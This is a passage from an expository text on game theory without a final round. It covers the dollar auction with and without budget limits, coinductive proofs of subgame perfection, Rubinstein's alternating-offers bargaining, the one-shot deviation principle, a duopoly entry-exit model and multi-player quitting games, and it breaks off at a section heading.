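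O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, studied a version in which a player may raise the bid by any number of nickels. He assumed that players stay silent if bidding would give them the same payoff. When both players have $2.50, the first bidder should open with 60 cents, and the other should stay silent.

The 60 cents comes from backward induction. In nickels, the dollar is worth 20 and each budget is 50. Nobody will add more than 19 to their own bid to win, because adding 20 would only break even.

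1. A bid of 50 wins, because nobody can top it. A player who has already bid 31 can reach 50 by adding 19, and will do so if the rival tops the 31.
2. A bid of 31 therefore wins against a rival who has bid less than that. The rival would have to jump straight to 50, which would cost more than 19.
3. A player who has already bid 12 can reach 31 by adding 19. By the same reasoning, a bid of 12 wins against a rival who has bid less than 12.
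4. The opener can bid 12 straight away, for a profit of 8 nickels. If she opened with less, her rival would bid 12 and win.

So the rule is to subtract 95 cents from the budget until between 5 and 95 cents remain, and to open with that amount. It gives some odd results:

| Each player's budget | Opening bid | Opener's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| $2.55 | $0.65 | $0.35 |
| $2.85 | $0.95 | $0.05 |
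| $2.90 | $0.05 | $0.95 |

Raising each bidder's budget from $2.85 to $2.90 lowers the opening bid from 95 cents to five, even though nobody ever spends the extra nickel. The opening bid also depends on what players do when they are indifferent. If they always bid, each step back is 20 nickels instead of 19, and the opening bid with $2.50 budgets falls to 50 cents.

In *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, Leininger (1989) re-examined O'Neill's game and found further strategic considerations that lead to new bidding strategies. He also dropped the minimum raise. According to *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017), bidders in that version can keep topping each other while the price rises more and more slowly toward a limit.

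Leininger later extended the analysis to players with different budgets and different values for the prize, and Dekel and colleagues credit him with most of their results. In one of their examples, the first bidder values the prize at 10.5 and has 20 to spend, while the second values it at 13.5 and has 15. Bids are whole numbers and may jump. Without budget limits, the second bidder would win at no cost. With these limits, the first bidder opens with 3 and wins, because her larger budget lets her outlast her rival.

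Shubik had left out limits on bids because he thought they produced nothing of general interest. O'Neill's answer suggests otherwise, but it is hard to use as a prediction because the players must know each other's budgets to the nickel and each be sure that the other has done the whole calculation. I would not expect this of two people bidding in a classroom, who have probably never thought about how much money the other is carrying.

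### Removing the limit

With no limit on bids, the game has two simple equilibria, one for each possible winner. Suppose Alice always continues and Bob always stops. If Alice stopped on one of her turns, she would give up 90 cents. If Bob continued for a while and then stopped, he would lose another ten cents for each extra bid, because Alice never stops. This is true however high the bids have gone. The same argument works with the roles reversed. Alice then stops on turn 1, and Bob gets the dollar free.

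Bob's one remaining deviation is to continue forever. Whether that would benefit him depends on the payoff for endless bidding. Dekel and colleagues set it at minus infinity, so Bob would rather stop. If the auctioneer instead refunded everyone when bidding never ended, Bob would prefer to continue forever once he had bid anything, and the strategies would not be subgame-perfect. Lescanne and Perrinel assign no payoff at all to endless play, and they let a deviating player change only finitely many choices, which rules out this deviation.

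"Both always stop" is not even a Nash equilibrium, because Alice gets 0 if she stops on turn 1 but 90 cents if she continues once and Bob then stops.

Lescanne and Perrinel were at first convinced that "both always stop" was an equilibrium, but changed their minds when they could not get a proof past Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The year before, Lescanne (2009), in *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using Coinduction*, had reported a Coq proof that the same strategies were subgame-perfect. The results differ because the payoffs in the 2009 paper give both players the value of the prize, even one who quits. Coq could not flag this, because it checks proofs about a game tree and not whether the tree describes the auction.

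Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove that the two equilibria above are the only subgame-perfect ones without randomising. They require play to end from every node, so the players cannot both continue forever. If both planned to stop at some point, there would be a turn where one player stops even though the other would be the next to stop if play continued. The player who stops would gain by continuing instead. So one player never stops, and the other, who is then bound to lose, should stop at every opportunity.

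With fixed steps, backward induction on the cut-off game makes one player always continue and the other always stop. Lescanne and Perrinel believed that earlier authors had cut the game off and found instead that both players give up at once. Which player wins depends on who has the last affordable bid. If we extend the limit by one bid at a time, the winner alternates between Alice and Bob, so the solutions never converge, unlike those of the bargaining game in the next section.

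Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, illustrates this with an even simpler game between Alice and Bob, in which whoever stops first gets 0 and the other gets 1. If the game is cut off after a fixed number of turns, the player with the last turn can continue there and win. Lescanne concludes that cutting a game off gives no clue about the infinite one, which seems to me too strong. In the dollar auction, we get one equilibrium of the unlimited auction if we always cut it off so that Alice has the last bid, and the other if Bob always has it. But truncation can't choose between them, because the rules of the unlimited auction give neither player the last bid.

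### Coinduction

Induction proves a claim about a finite tree by starting at the end points and working up. The unlimited auction has no last turn to start from, so Lescanne and Perrinel use coinduction, a method that computer scientists developed for reasoning about processes that may run forever. They start with the whole infinite tree and remove one layer. They assume that the claim holds for what is left, then check that it also holds for the layer they removed.

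The claim is that when Alice always stops and Bob always continues, neither gains by changing a single choice. We can check this by isolating round n, where both players have already bid 10n cents.

- On Alice's turn, stopping gives her −10n. If she continues, Bob continues too and she stops on her next turn, which gives her −10n − 10. She is right to stop.
- On Bob's turn, stopping gives him −10n. If he continues, Alice stops and he gets 90 − 10n. He is right to continue.

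The remaining tree is the same as the original, with n + 1 in place of n. The check does not depend on the value of n, so it covers every round.

The proof assumes the claim about the remaining tree, but it isn't circular, because any counterexample would occur at a particular node, a finite number of turns from the start, and the check for that round would have failed. Coinduction therefore suits claims that nothing goes wrong anywhere, but not claims that something eventually happens. For example, if both players always continue, the statement "if play ends from the next round on, it ends from this one" is true in every round, but play never ends. Abramsky and Winschel therefore use induction to define what it means for play to end, and coinduction to define subgame perfection.

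Their definition tests one choice at a time. They prove that this is enough without the usual assumption that the distant future has little effect on payoffs. But the result depends on leaving endless play out of the comparison. In Solan and Vieille's game from the previous section, the strategies "Alice always stops, Bob never does" would pass their test, even though Alice gains by continuing forever. The dollar auction avoids this problem if we treat endless bidding as ruinous.

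### Can endless escalation be rational?

Lescanne and Perrinel argue that endless bidding can be rational. Whenever it is Alice's turn, there is an equilibrium in which she continues and Bob stops from then on, so they count continuing as rational. The same is true on Bob's turn, with the roles reversed. If each player always acts on the equilibrium that favours him or her, the bidding never ends, and every choice is rational in this sense. Lescanne defends the same conclusion in *The risk of divergence* (2015).

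To follow this path, Alice must expect on each of her turns that Bob is about to stop, and Bob must expect the same of her on each of his. These beliefs cannot both be correct, and on an endless path they are all wrong, because the auction would end as soon as one was right. Each choice belongs to some equilibrium, but the players never follow any of those equilibria all the way through.

I think Abramsky and Winschel raise the strongest objection. Once both players have continued for one round, they know they are not in either of the two equilibria, because in each one a player would already have stopped. Alice can still hope that Bob will stop from now on, but in the equilibrium she relied on, he would have done so already. Bob faced the same difficulty in the centipede game when Ann passed. Abramsky and Winschel conclude that an analysis of escalation needs an explicit model of what the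 players believe.

A simple model of this kind makes Alice quit. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob will never stop, and that otherwise he stops half the time on each turn. At the start she gives him a 45% chance of stopping on his next turn. Each time he continues, she becomes more convinced that he is stubborn:

| Times Bob has continued | Alice's estimate that he will stop next |
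|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 6 | 6% |

She continues only if she thinks the chance that he will stop is above 10%, so she quits after his sixth bid, having lost 60 cents. She would continue forever only if she still thought that chance was high enough however many times he continued.

Such beliefs can even be correct. Dekel and colleagues show that the unlimited auction also has equilibria in which players randomise. In one of them, each player stops with probability 10% on every turn, which leaves the other indifferent between stopping and continuing. Both players then have accurate beliefs, and nothing that happens gives them a reason to change their minds. The bidding can last many turns, but it ends with probability 1. A player who correctly expected endless bidding would quit, provided the payoff assigned to endless bidding reflects the money lost.

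Lescanne and Perrinel defend leaving the payoff for endless play undefined because nobody could finish computing it, and they ask whether anyone would care about a payoff due in infinitely many years. But in one variant they mention, the bidders pay as they go, so their losses grow the whole time. Without a payoff for endless play, one cannot compare it with quitting, so calling each step rational does not establish that the whole path is rational. In the 2009 paper, "both never stop" counts as a Nash equilibrium only because there is no payoff to compare. By 2011 Lescanne had accepted part of the criticism, writing that an escalating player should at some point revise the belief that resources are infinite.

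That leaves long but finite escalation. If Alice opens for certain and both players then stop with probability 10% on each turn, the auctioneer collects a dollar on average. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that no equilibrium of the original auction, with any number of bidders, has average revenue above the prize's value, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. A bidder can always stay out and get 0, so nobody enters expecting a loss. But average revenue can be much lower. With two bidders and five-cent steps, if the second answers an opening bid of five cents with probability x, average revenue is 5 + 100x cents, and x can be anything from 0 to 0.95. When x is 0, the opener gets the dollar for five cents because the other bidder expects to gain nothing from bidding.

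Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in experiments may be a failure to coordinate on one of these many equilibria. Equilibrium play alone produces less escalation than the experiments show. In the simplified auction, bidding passes a dollar only if the players continue 20 times after Alice's opening bid, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Smaller bid steps raise this only to about 14%, and no equilibrium of the two-player game gives a higher probability. If most people bid more than the prize is worth, either they care about something besides money, such as beating the other bidder, or each keeps wrongly expecting the other to give way.

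## Bargaining without a deadline

In the dollar auction, the player who could afford the last bid won, no matter how far away that bid was. Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game can also go on forever, but delay shrinks the prize, so a distant last round has very little effect on the first.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, asked how two people would divide a pie if they took turns making offers. Alice proposes a split. Bob can accept it, which ends the game, or reject it and propose his own split in the next round. Alice then has the same choice. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, half the pie is worth 0.5 in round 1, 0.45 in round 2 and 0.405 in round 3. If the players never agree, both get 0.

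### Solutions with a deadline

Suppose first that both players get nothing unless they agree within a fixed number of rounds.

- **One round.** This is the ultimatum game. Alice claims the whole pie and Bob accepts.
- **Two rounds.** If Bob rejects, he can claim the whole pie in round 2, which is worth d to him in round 1. Alice therefore offers him d and keeps 1 − d.
- **Three rounds.** If Bob rejects, he becomes the proposer with two rounds left and keeps 1 − d, which is worth d(1 − d) to him now. Alice offers him that and keeps 1 − d + d².

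Each extra round repeats the same step. The proposer's share is 1 minus d times the share that a proposer would get with one round fewer. With T rounds, Alice's share is therefore 1 − d + d² − d³ and so on, up to the term in d^(T−1), which adds up to

(1 − (−d)^T) / (1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the shares are:

| Rounds allowed | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
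| 3 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 21 | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| 50 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 51 | 0.529 | 0.471 |

In the short games, the player who would make the last offer gets most of the pie. That advantage shrinks as the deadline gets later, because (−d)^T goes to zero. Alice's share approaches 1/(1 + d), which is 0.526 when d is 0.9.

### The only subgame-perfect outcome without a deadline

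Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that any split can result from a Nash equilibrium of the unlimited game. Suppose both players always propose 20% for Alice and 80% for Bob, and each refuses anything less than that share. Neither can gain by deviating alone. But if Alice offered Bob 75%, his strategy would have him refuse it to get 80% in the next round, which is worth only 72% now. He would do better to accept, so his threat to refuse is empty and the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

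Only one outcome is subgame-perfect. To prove this, let M be the highest payoff a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the lowest, both measured at the time of the proposal. These numbers are the same in every round, because each rejection leads to the same game with the roles reversed.

1. If Bob rejects Alice's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets at most M, which is worth dM now. He therefore accepts anything above dM, so Alice can get as close as she likes to 1 − dM. Hence m ≥ 1 − dM.
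2. If Bob rejects, he also gets at least m in the next round, so he refuses anything below dm. An agreement now leaves Alice with at most 1 − dm. A rejection leaves her with at most 1 − m in the next round, which is worth d − dm now, and that is less. Hence M ≤ 1 − dm.
3. Together, the two inequalities give M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal. Then m = 1 − dm, so m = 1/(1 + d).

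Bob can secure d/(1 + d) by rejecting and becoming the proposer. The two payoffs add up to 1, and any delay would shrink the total, so the players agree in round 1.

Rubinstein's original proof was difficult. Rasmusen (2001) credits an easier one to John Sutton, who probably first published it with Avner Shaked in 1984. Ray's version lets the players differ in patience. If Alice's discount factor is d₁ and Bob's is d₂, Alice gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the pie when she proposes first. Her share is 71% if d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 0.8, and 36% if those values are swapped.

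### Why a distant deadline does not matter here

The proof produces the same numbers as backward induction, even though it has no final node. Nobody can get more than the whole pie, so M is at most 1. With d = 0.9, step 1 gives m ≥ 0.1, and step 2 gives M ≤ 0.91. Putting 0.91 into step 1 gives m ≥ 0.181, and step 2 then gives M ≤ 0.837. These bounds are Alice's shares in the table above. Her shares in games with an even number of rounds are lower limits on what she can get without a deadline, and her shares in games with an odd number are upper limits. Whatever the players would do after round 50, her share must lie between 0.524 and 0.529.

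This works because a change in the next proposer's share changes the current one by only d times as much. A loss from delay is not enough by itself to make the method work. Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each player loses a fixed amount per round, and found that the first proposer gets the whole pie if she loses less per round than the other player. But if both players lose 0.05 per round, the result depends on the number of rounds. With one round, Alice gets everything. With two, Bob could get 1 − 0.05 by waiting, so Alice keeps only 0.05. With three, Bob would keep 0.05 in the second round but lose 0.05 by waiting for it, so Alice gets everything again. Her share keeps alternating between 1 and 0.05 as we add rounds.

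Without a deadline, Alice can get any share from 0.05 to 1 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, she might get 0.6 whenever she proposes and 0.55 whenever Bob does. Bob will accept 0.4 because waiting would get him 0.45 − 0.05, and Alice will accept 0.55 because waiting would get her 0.6 − 0.05.

Even proportional shrinking is not enough with three players. Ray sets out a result by Herrero and Shaked for a game in which the first player to reject an offer makes the next one. If d is above one half, there is an equilibrium in which Alice claims the whole pie and Bob and Carol agree to get nothing. If Alice offered any other split, either Bob or Carol would get at most half. That player would reject the offer and claim the whole pie in the next round, which is worth d now. If Bob rejected Alice's claim to the whole pie, one of the others would reject any proposal that gave him a share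 and claim the whole pie, so he would still get nothing. With two players this punishment fails, because the proposer can offer the only responder more than d.

With a deadline, the solution to the three-player game depends on whether the number of rounds left is odd or even. With one round left, the proposer gets everything. With two rounds left, each responder can get d by rejecting, and the proposer cannot offer more than half to both, so at least one rejects and the proposer gets nothing. With three rounds left, a responder who rejected would become the proposer with two rounds left and get nothing, so both accept an offer of nothing and the current proposer gets everything.

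### The one-shot deviation principle

The proof for two players rules out any other outcome, but we still need strategies that produce this one. Let the proposer always claim 1/(1 + d), and let the responder accept any offer of at least d/(1 + d) and refuse anything lower. With d = 0.9, these shares are 0.526 and 0.474.

A responder who rejects gets 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474, so they should accept at least that much and refuse anything less. A proposer who claims more than 0.526 is refused and gets 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.426, while one who claims less gets less. So neither player can gain from a one-shot deviation, which changes a single choice and keeps the rest of the strategy the same.

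Alice moves in every round, though, and she might gain by changing infinitely many choices together. The one-shot deviation principle rules this out. Under this principle, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain from a one-shot deviation in any subgame. The proof in the first section covers finite games of perfect information. In infinite games the principle needs a further condition, usually continuity at infinity. This means that for any ε > 0, there is a round K such that any two plays with the same moves up to round K give each player payoffs within ε of each other.

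Rubinstein's game meets this condition because everything after round K is worth at most d^K. When d is 0.9, events after round 44 change a payoff by less than 0.01.

*Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that reduces an infinite deviation to a finite one. Suppose Alice could gain 0.02 by changing infinitely many choices. She could instead follow the new plan for 44 rounds and then return to her original strategy. Her payoff would be less than 0.01 below what the full plan would give her, so she would still gain. Because she would be changing her strategy only within the first 44 rounds, the argument for finite games shows that some one-shot deviation would also be profitable.

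### When the one-shot test fails

The problem with the person in the first section who chose "bad" every day also arises in a stop-or-continue game. Suppose a single player gets 0 by stopping in any period and 1 by continuing forever. The plan "always stop" passes every one-shot test, but she would gain 1 by continuing forever, so the plan is not even a Nash equilibrium. Continuity at infinity fails because a play that stops after a million periods and one that never stops share their first million moves, but their payoffs differ by 1.

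*Does backwards induction imply subgame perfection* describes a version in which two players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 moves in odd periods and Player 2 in even ones. Each gets −1/t if play stops in an odd period t, 1/t if it stops in an even period t, and 1 if it never stops. Suppose Player 1 always continues and Player 2 always stops, so that both get 1/2. Player 1 is right to continue, since stopping would give a negative payoff. If Player 2 waited one turn before stopping, both would get only 1/4, but if she never stopped, both would get 1.

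The paper proves that the one-shot test is reliable if payoffs are lower semicontinuous, a weaker condition than continuity at infinity. In a stop-or-continue game, this means that the payoff from never stopping is at most the limit of the payoffs from stopping later and later. The test therefore allows a sudden drop in payoff at infinity, but it can fail if there is a sudden rise. The general theorem applies to any notion of closeness between plays for which the set of all plays is compact and the plays through each node form a closed set. If each player moves only finitely often in any play, the test works for any payoffs, because every deviation has a last move.

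A payoff that falls at infinity can instead leave a game without an equilibrium, as it did for the player who always gained by stopping later. The one-shot test is reliable in her game and correctly rejects every plan. When stopping pays 0 and never stopping pays 1, continuing forever is an equilibrium, but the test also wrongly accepts "always stop". Continuity at infinity rules out both the fall and the rise in payoff.

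*Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (Streufert, 2023) extends the test to games with hidden moves. One example is the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the town cannot tell a real alarm from a false one. Checking changes to one choice at a time is not enough in such games, so Streufert divides the tree into pieces, each running from the start of one subgame to the start of the next ones. He proves that a set of pure strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when no player can gain by changing their choices within a single piece, as long as possible losses shrink to nothing along every infinite play. In the voting game each round would be a piece, but the theorem does not cover that game's equilibrium because both sides randomise.

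Capucci and colleagues point out that Abramsky and Winschel's proof, which does not assume continuity, fails to establish the principle because it defines subgame perfection by a one-shot test. They add that the dollar auction is continuous at infinity if endless bidding costs an infinite amount and one measures payoffs on a scale that puts enormous losses close together. The test is therefore reliable in that auction, even though the solutions of versions with a last bid do not converge as the limit on bidding is raised.

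### What truncation can prove

Fudenberg and Levine first published their theorem on truncated games and epsilon-equilibria, mentioned earlier in the discussion of the voting game, in 1983. It applies to games that are continuous at infinity. According to He and Sun (2020), the same work established that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in infinite games with finitely many actions at each stage. Rubinstein's players can propose any fraction of the pie, so this existence result doesn't cover his game, which needs the direct construction above.

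Bargaining shows why the theorem uses approximate equilibria. Suppose Alice and Bob follow their unlimited strategies in a game with a deadline after round 50. In the last round, the responder refuses any offer below 0.474, although refusing now leaves her with nothing. Accepting an offer of 0.47 would therefore gain her 0.47. But discounted to round 1, that gain is worth only 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.47, or less than 0.003. The strategies are therefore an epsilon-equilibrium with ε = 0.003 if we discount every gain to round 1.

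Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, propose a stricter standard that measures each gain at the time of the choice. The refusal in round 50 fails that standard badly. Their version seems better for predicting behaviour, since a person in round 50 has little reason to care how small the loss looked 49 rounds earlier. But discounting to the start does no harm in finding equilibria of the infinite game, because the artificial last round disappears as the horizon grows.

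*Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) later gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of epsilon-equilibria of games with fewer strategies. For example, the games with fewer strategies might limit the number of rounds or allow offers only in whole cents.

### Fake backward induction

The bargaining proof was short because every round was the same apart from the roles. Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026), in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, study a stop-or-continue game in which the situation keeps changing. A market has room for at most two firms. In each period, the active firms earn profits, and newcomers may pay to enter if there is space. All active firms then decide simultaneously whether to pay a fixed cost and stay, or leave for good and get 0. Their technologies improve at random, and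 market conditions also vary.

Backward induction can solve some games without a last period if the situation can change in only one direction. In a race where nobody loses ground, for example, the analyst can start with the most advanced positions. The market game has no such order, because a market with two advanced firms may lose one, gain a newcomer and later have two advanced firms again.

Abbring and colleagues found a substitute for a final node. Suppose two equally advanced firms are deciding whether to stay. Before paying the cost of staying, a firm expects 10 from the future if it stays alone and 4 if both stay. If they use the same strategy, there are three cases:

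| Cost of staying | What the firms do | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both stay | 2 |
| 7 | Each stays with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| 12 | Both leave | 0 |

When the cost is 7, a firm that stays gets 4 − 7 = −3 if its rival stays and 10 − 7 = 3 if its rival leaves. With equal chances of each, it expects 0. A firm that randomises between staying and leaving must always expect 0, because that is what it would get by leaving. So the analyst knows the payoff at this node without solving the rest of the game. Abbring and colleagues call their method "fake backward induction" because it treats such nodes like terminal nodes even though play may continue.

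In all three cases, the payoff is 4 minus the cost, or 0 if the cost exceeds 4. The value of staying alone affects how often the firms leave but not their expected payoff. The analyst can therefore calculate what two advanced firms are worth before knowing what either would be worth alone.

For a simple illustration, suppose each of two firms with the best technology earns 2 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and the cost of staying is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. Let v be the value of the future to each firm if both stay. In the next period it will earn 2, plus either 0 or v minus that period's cost, whichever is larger. The second part averages v²/20, so

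v = 0.9 × (2 + v²/20) = 1.8 + 0.045v².

The solution in the possible range is about 1.976. To find it without algebra, the analyst can guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Starting from 0 gives 1.8, 1.946 and 1.970. Starting from 10 gives 6.3, 3.59, 2.38 and 2.05. Both sequences approach 1.976 because discounting reduces the error at each step, as it did in the bargaining proof.

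With two levels of technology, basic and advanced, the calculation takes the possible markets in this order:

1. Two advanced firms.
2. A basic firm facing an advanced rival. If the basic firm catches up, the market becomes the one in step 1.
3. An advanced firm that is alone or faces a basic rival. The analyst solves these two cases together, because basic rivals may come and go.
4. Two basic firms. If both might leave, each again expects 0.
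5. A basic firm alone.

The last step determines the remaining entry and exit decisions. With more technology levels, the calculation starts at the best technology and works down to the worst. It therefore uses technology to order the steps, as ordinary backward induction uses time.

This order requires that firms never lose technology they have gained. Otherwise, the equation for two advanced firms would include the values of markets with basic firms, which the analyst has not yet calculated. Better technology must also never reduce a firm's profit or its prospects for further progress, and a rival's presence or progress must never raise the firm's profit. Entry must not be cheaper against a stronger incumbent. Finally, profits must have an upper limit, lasting market conditions must take finitely many values, and temporary shocks must vary smoothly enough that exact ties between costs and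 benefits have probability zero.

Abbring and colleagues also restrict the strategies. Firms in the same position must behave in the same way, they may respond only to current conditions that affect payoffs, and a more advanced firm never leaves while a less advanced rival might stay. With these restrictions and positive entry costs, the equilibrium is unique except with probability zero. The last restriction matters because, if two unequal firms would each profit alone but lose money together, there may also be equilibria in which the better firm leaves or both randomise. They exclude these equilibria because more profitable firms survive more often in real data, and because a planner maximising total benefits would never keep the worse firm instead of the better one. Uniqueness here therefore depends on reasons for preferring one equilibrium, whereas in two-player bargaining subgame perfection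 alone left only one outcome.

The check that the result is an equilibrium uses one-shot deviations. The cost of staying can have no upper limit, so the game may not be continuous at infinity. The check therefore relies on a separate proof from earlier work that the one-shot deviation test is still valid in this kind of game.

The method is fast enough to compare many policies. In an invented market with 30 levels of technology and 240 possible sizes, computing an equilibrium took 10.2 seconds on one processor core. The comparison covered 61 entry fees, in combination with price regulation and payments to firms. The best of these fees raised the market's expected benefit from 0.080 without any regulation to 0.148, close to the 0.150 that a planner could achieve.

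The proof does not extend to three firms with different technologies, because it requires a firm to be worth at least as much alone as with an equally advanced rival. When there is room for three firms, an advanced rival can make a firm better off by discouraging two basic firms from entering. The payoff from randomising would still be 0, but the firms might no longer randomise in the cases where the method assumes they do.

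## Several players who can each end the game at any time

In each round of a quitting game, all the players simultaneously choose whether to quit or continue. The game ends as soon as somebody quits, and the payoffs depend only on who quit in that round. In the games below, everyone gets 0 if nobody ever quits.

Generalised backward induction always solves such a game when the number of rounds is limited, as it did for the audit game with a limit. If play can continue forever, nobody knows whether every four-player quitting game has even an approximate equilibrium.

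### Taking turns to quit

The best-known example has three players and comes from Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*. These are its payoffs:

| Who quits | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Carol | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice and Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob and Carol | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol and Alice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
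| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players' positions are alike if we think of them as sitting in a circle. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player round the circle gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. Alice would most like Carol to quit alone, because Alice would then get 3.

In one equilibrium the players take turns. Alice quits with probability 1/2 in round 1, Bob does so in round 2 and Carol in round 3, and then it is Alice's turn again. Nobody quits out of turn. Alice ends the game with probability 4/7, Bob with probability 2/7 and Carol with probability 1/7, so Alice expects

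4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 0 + 1/7 × 3 = 1.

The same calculation gives Bob 2 and Carol 1. After a round in which nobody quits, these payoffs move one place round the circle. Alice therefore expects 1 at the start of her own turn, 1 at the start of Bob's and 2 at the start of Carol's. We can now check her choices:

- **On her own turn**, quitting gives her 1. Continuing leads to Bob's turn, which is also worth 1 to her.
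- **On Bob's turn**, continuing gives her 0 if he quits and leads to Carol's turn, worth 2, if he does not. The average is 1. Quitting gives her 1 whatever Bob does.
- **On Carol's turn**, continuing gives her 3 if Carol quits and leads back to her own turn, worth 1, if Carol does not. The average is 2. Quitting gives her 0 or 1, for an average of 1/2.

Alice cannot gain from a one-shot deviation. She can't gain by changing infinitely many choices either, because Bob or Carol will eventually end the game regardless, so her plans for distant rounds hardly affect her expected payoff. For example, if she never quits, Bob ends the game with probability 2/3 and Carol with probability 1/3, and her expected payoff is still 1. The same holds for Bob and Carol, so the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

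### Why the players cannot repeat the same probabilities

In the audit game without a limit, both sides used the same probabilities in every round. No equilibrium of this game has that form. There are four cases:

- If nobody ever quits, any player would gain 1 by quitting.
- If only Alice ever quits, Carol gets 0. By quitting in round 1 she would get 1, whether or not Alice quits in that round too.
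- If only Alice and Bob ever quit, Bob should stop doing so. Alice would then eventually quit alone and he would get 3, the highest payoff in the game.
- Suppose all three quit with positive probability, and Carol is at least as likely to quit in each round as Bob. If Alice never quits, the game is at least as likely to end with Carol quitting alone, which gives Alice 3, as with Bob quitting alone, which gives her 0. If they quit together she gets 1. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1. Quitting is worth less than 1, because Carol might quit in the same round.

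So Alice will quit only if Bob is more likely to quit than Carol. By the same reasoning, Bob will quit only if Carol is more likely to quit than Alice, and Carol only if Alice is more likely to quit than Bob. These three conditions can't all be true at once.

The second and third cases apply to the other players too, since the positions are alike. According to *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*, the game also has no epsilon-equilibrium with constant probabilities when epsilon is small, although similar two-player games do.

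### The same game with a last round

Limiting the number of rounds removes the cycle. Suppose there is only one round, and each player quits with probability x. If Alice quits, she gets 1 unless Carol also quits, so her average payoff is 1 − x. If she continues, her average payoff is 3x(1 − x) + x². These payoffs are equal when x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, which is the round's only equilibrium.

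In earlier rounds, continuing may also lead to another round. If v is each player's expected payoff in the next round, the condition becomes

1 − x = 3x(1 − x) + x² + (1 − x)²v.

Each player's payoff in the current round is 1 − x, which serves as v for the round before. Backward induction gives a single solution at each step:

| Rounds left | Each player's probability of quitting now | Each player's expected payoff |
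|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.879 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

Adding a round roughly halves the probability of quitting in the first round. As the maximum number of rounds grows, the backward-induction solutions approach "nobody ever quits", which gives a payoff of 0 and is not an equilibrium. The same problem arose for the player who always gained by stopping later, but here the unlimited game does have an equilibrium, which the backward-induction solutions do not approach.

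### Epsilon-equilibria for two players and for more

The usual proofs that a game has an equilibrium rely on fixed-point theorems, which require payoffs to vary continuously with the players' strategies. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) identifies the lack of continuity as the main difficulty in games of this kind. For example, if only Alice ever quits, she gets 1 if she quits with the same positive probability each round, however small, but 0 if that probability is zero. Theorists therefore usually look for epsilon-equilibria.

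For two players, Shmaya and Solan (2004), in *Two-Player Nonzero-Sum Stopping Games in Discrete Time*, settled the question for a wider class of games. In a stopping game, the payoffs can change from round to round and can depend on random events that all the players observe. Shmaya and Solan proved that every two-player stopping game has an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive ε, as long as the largest payoff that could arise, positive or negative, has a finite average size. When the players know all future payoffs in advance, the proof runs as follows:

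1. Take any two rounds, such as 10 and 25, and imagine a game that starts in round 10 and jumps back there whenever it reaches round 25. Earlier results guarantee that such a repeating game has an epsilon-equilibrium that also repeats.
2. Give each pair of rounds a colour according to the payoffs in that equilibrium, with the same colour for nearly equal payoffs. A finite number of colours is enough.
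3. By a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1930, there is an infinite sequence of rounds in which every pair has the same colour.
4. Let the players follow the first repeating equilibrium from the first round of this sequence to the second, then switch to the next one, and so on. They expect nearly the same payoffs in every stretch.
5. If the sequence starts after the first round of the game, solve the rounds before it as a finite game that pays these common payoffs if nobody stops.

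Step 4 needs care, because a player with a negative payoff might prefer to continue forever and get 0. Shmaya and Solan use repeating equilibria in which that player's opponent has at least a fixed chance of stopping in every stretch, so the game ends even if the player always continues.

With three or more players the results are less complete. Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player quitting game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which either each player's probability of quitting never changes or at most one player might quit in each round, as in the cycle above. Solan and Vieille proved in 2001 that any quitting game has an epsilon-equilibrium if each player prefers quitting alone to quitting with others. The game above meets this condition if we allow ties, since Alice gets 1 by quitting alone and either 1 or 0 by quitting with others.

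Solan and Vieille found a four-player game in which, for small ε, every ε-equilibrium has quitting probabilities that change between rounds and some rounds in which at least two players might quit. The simplest strategies that work in this game repeat every two rounds, according to *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2011).

### A public random signal

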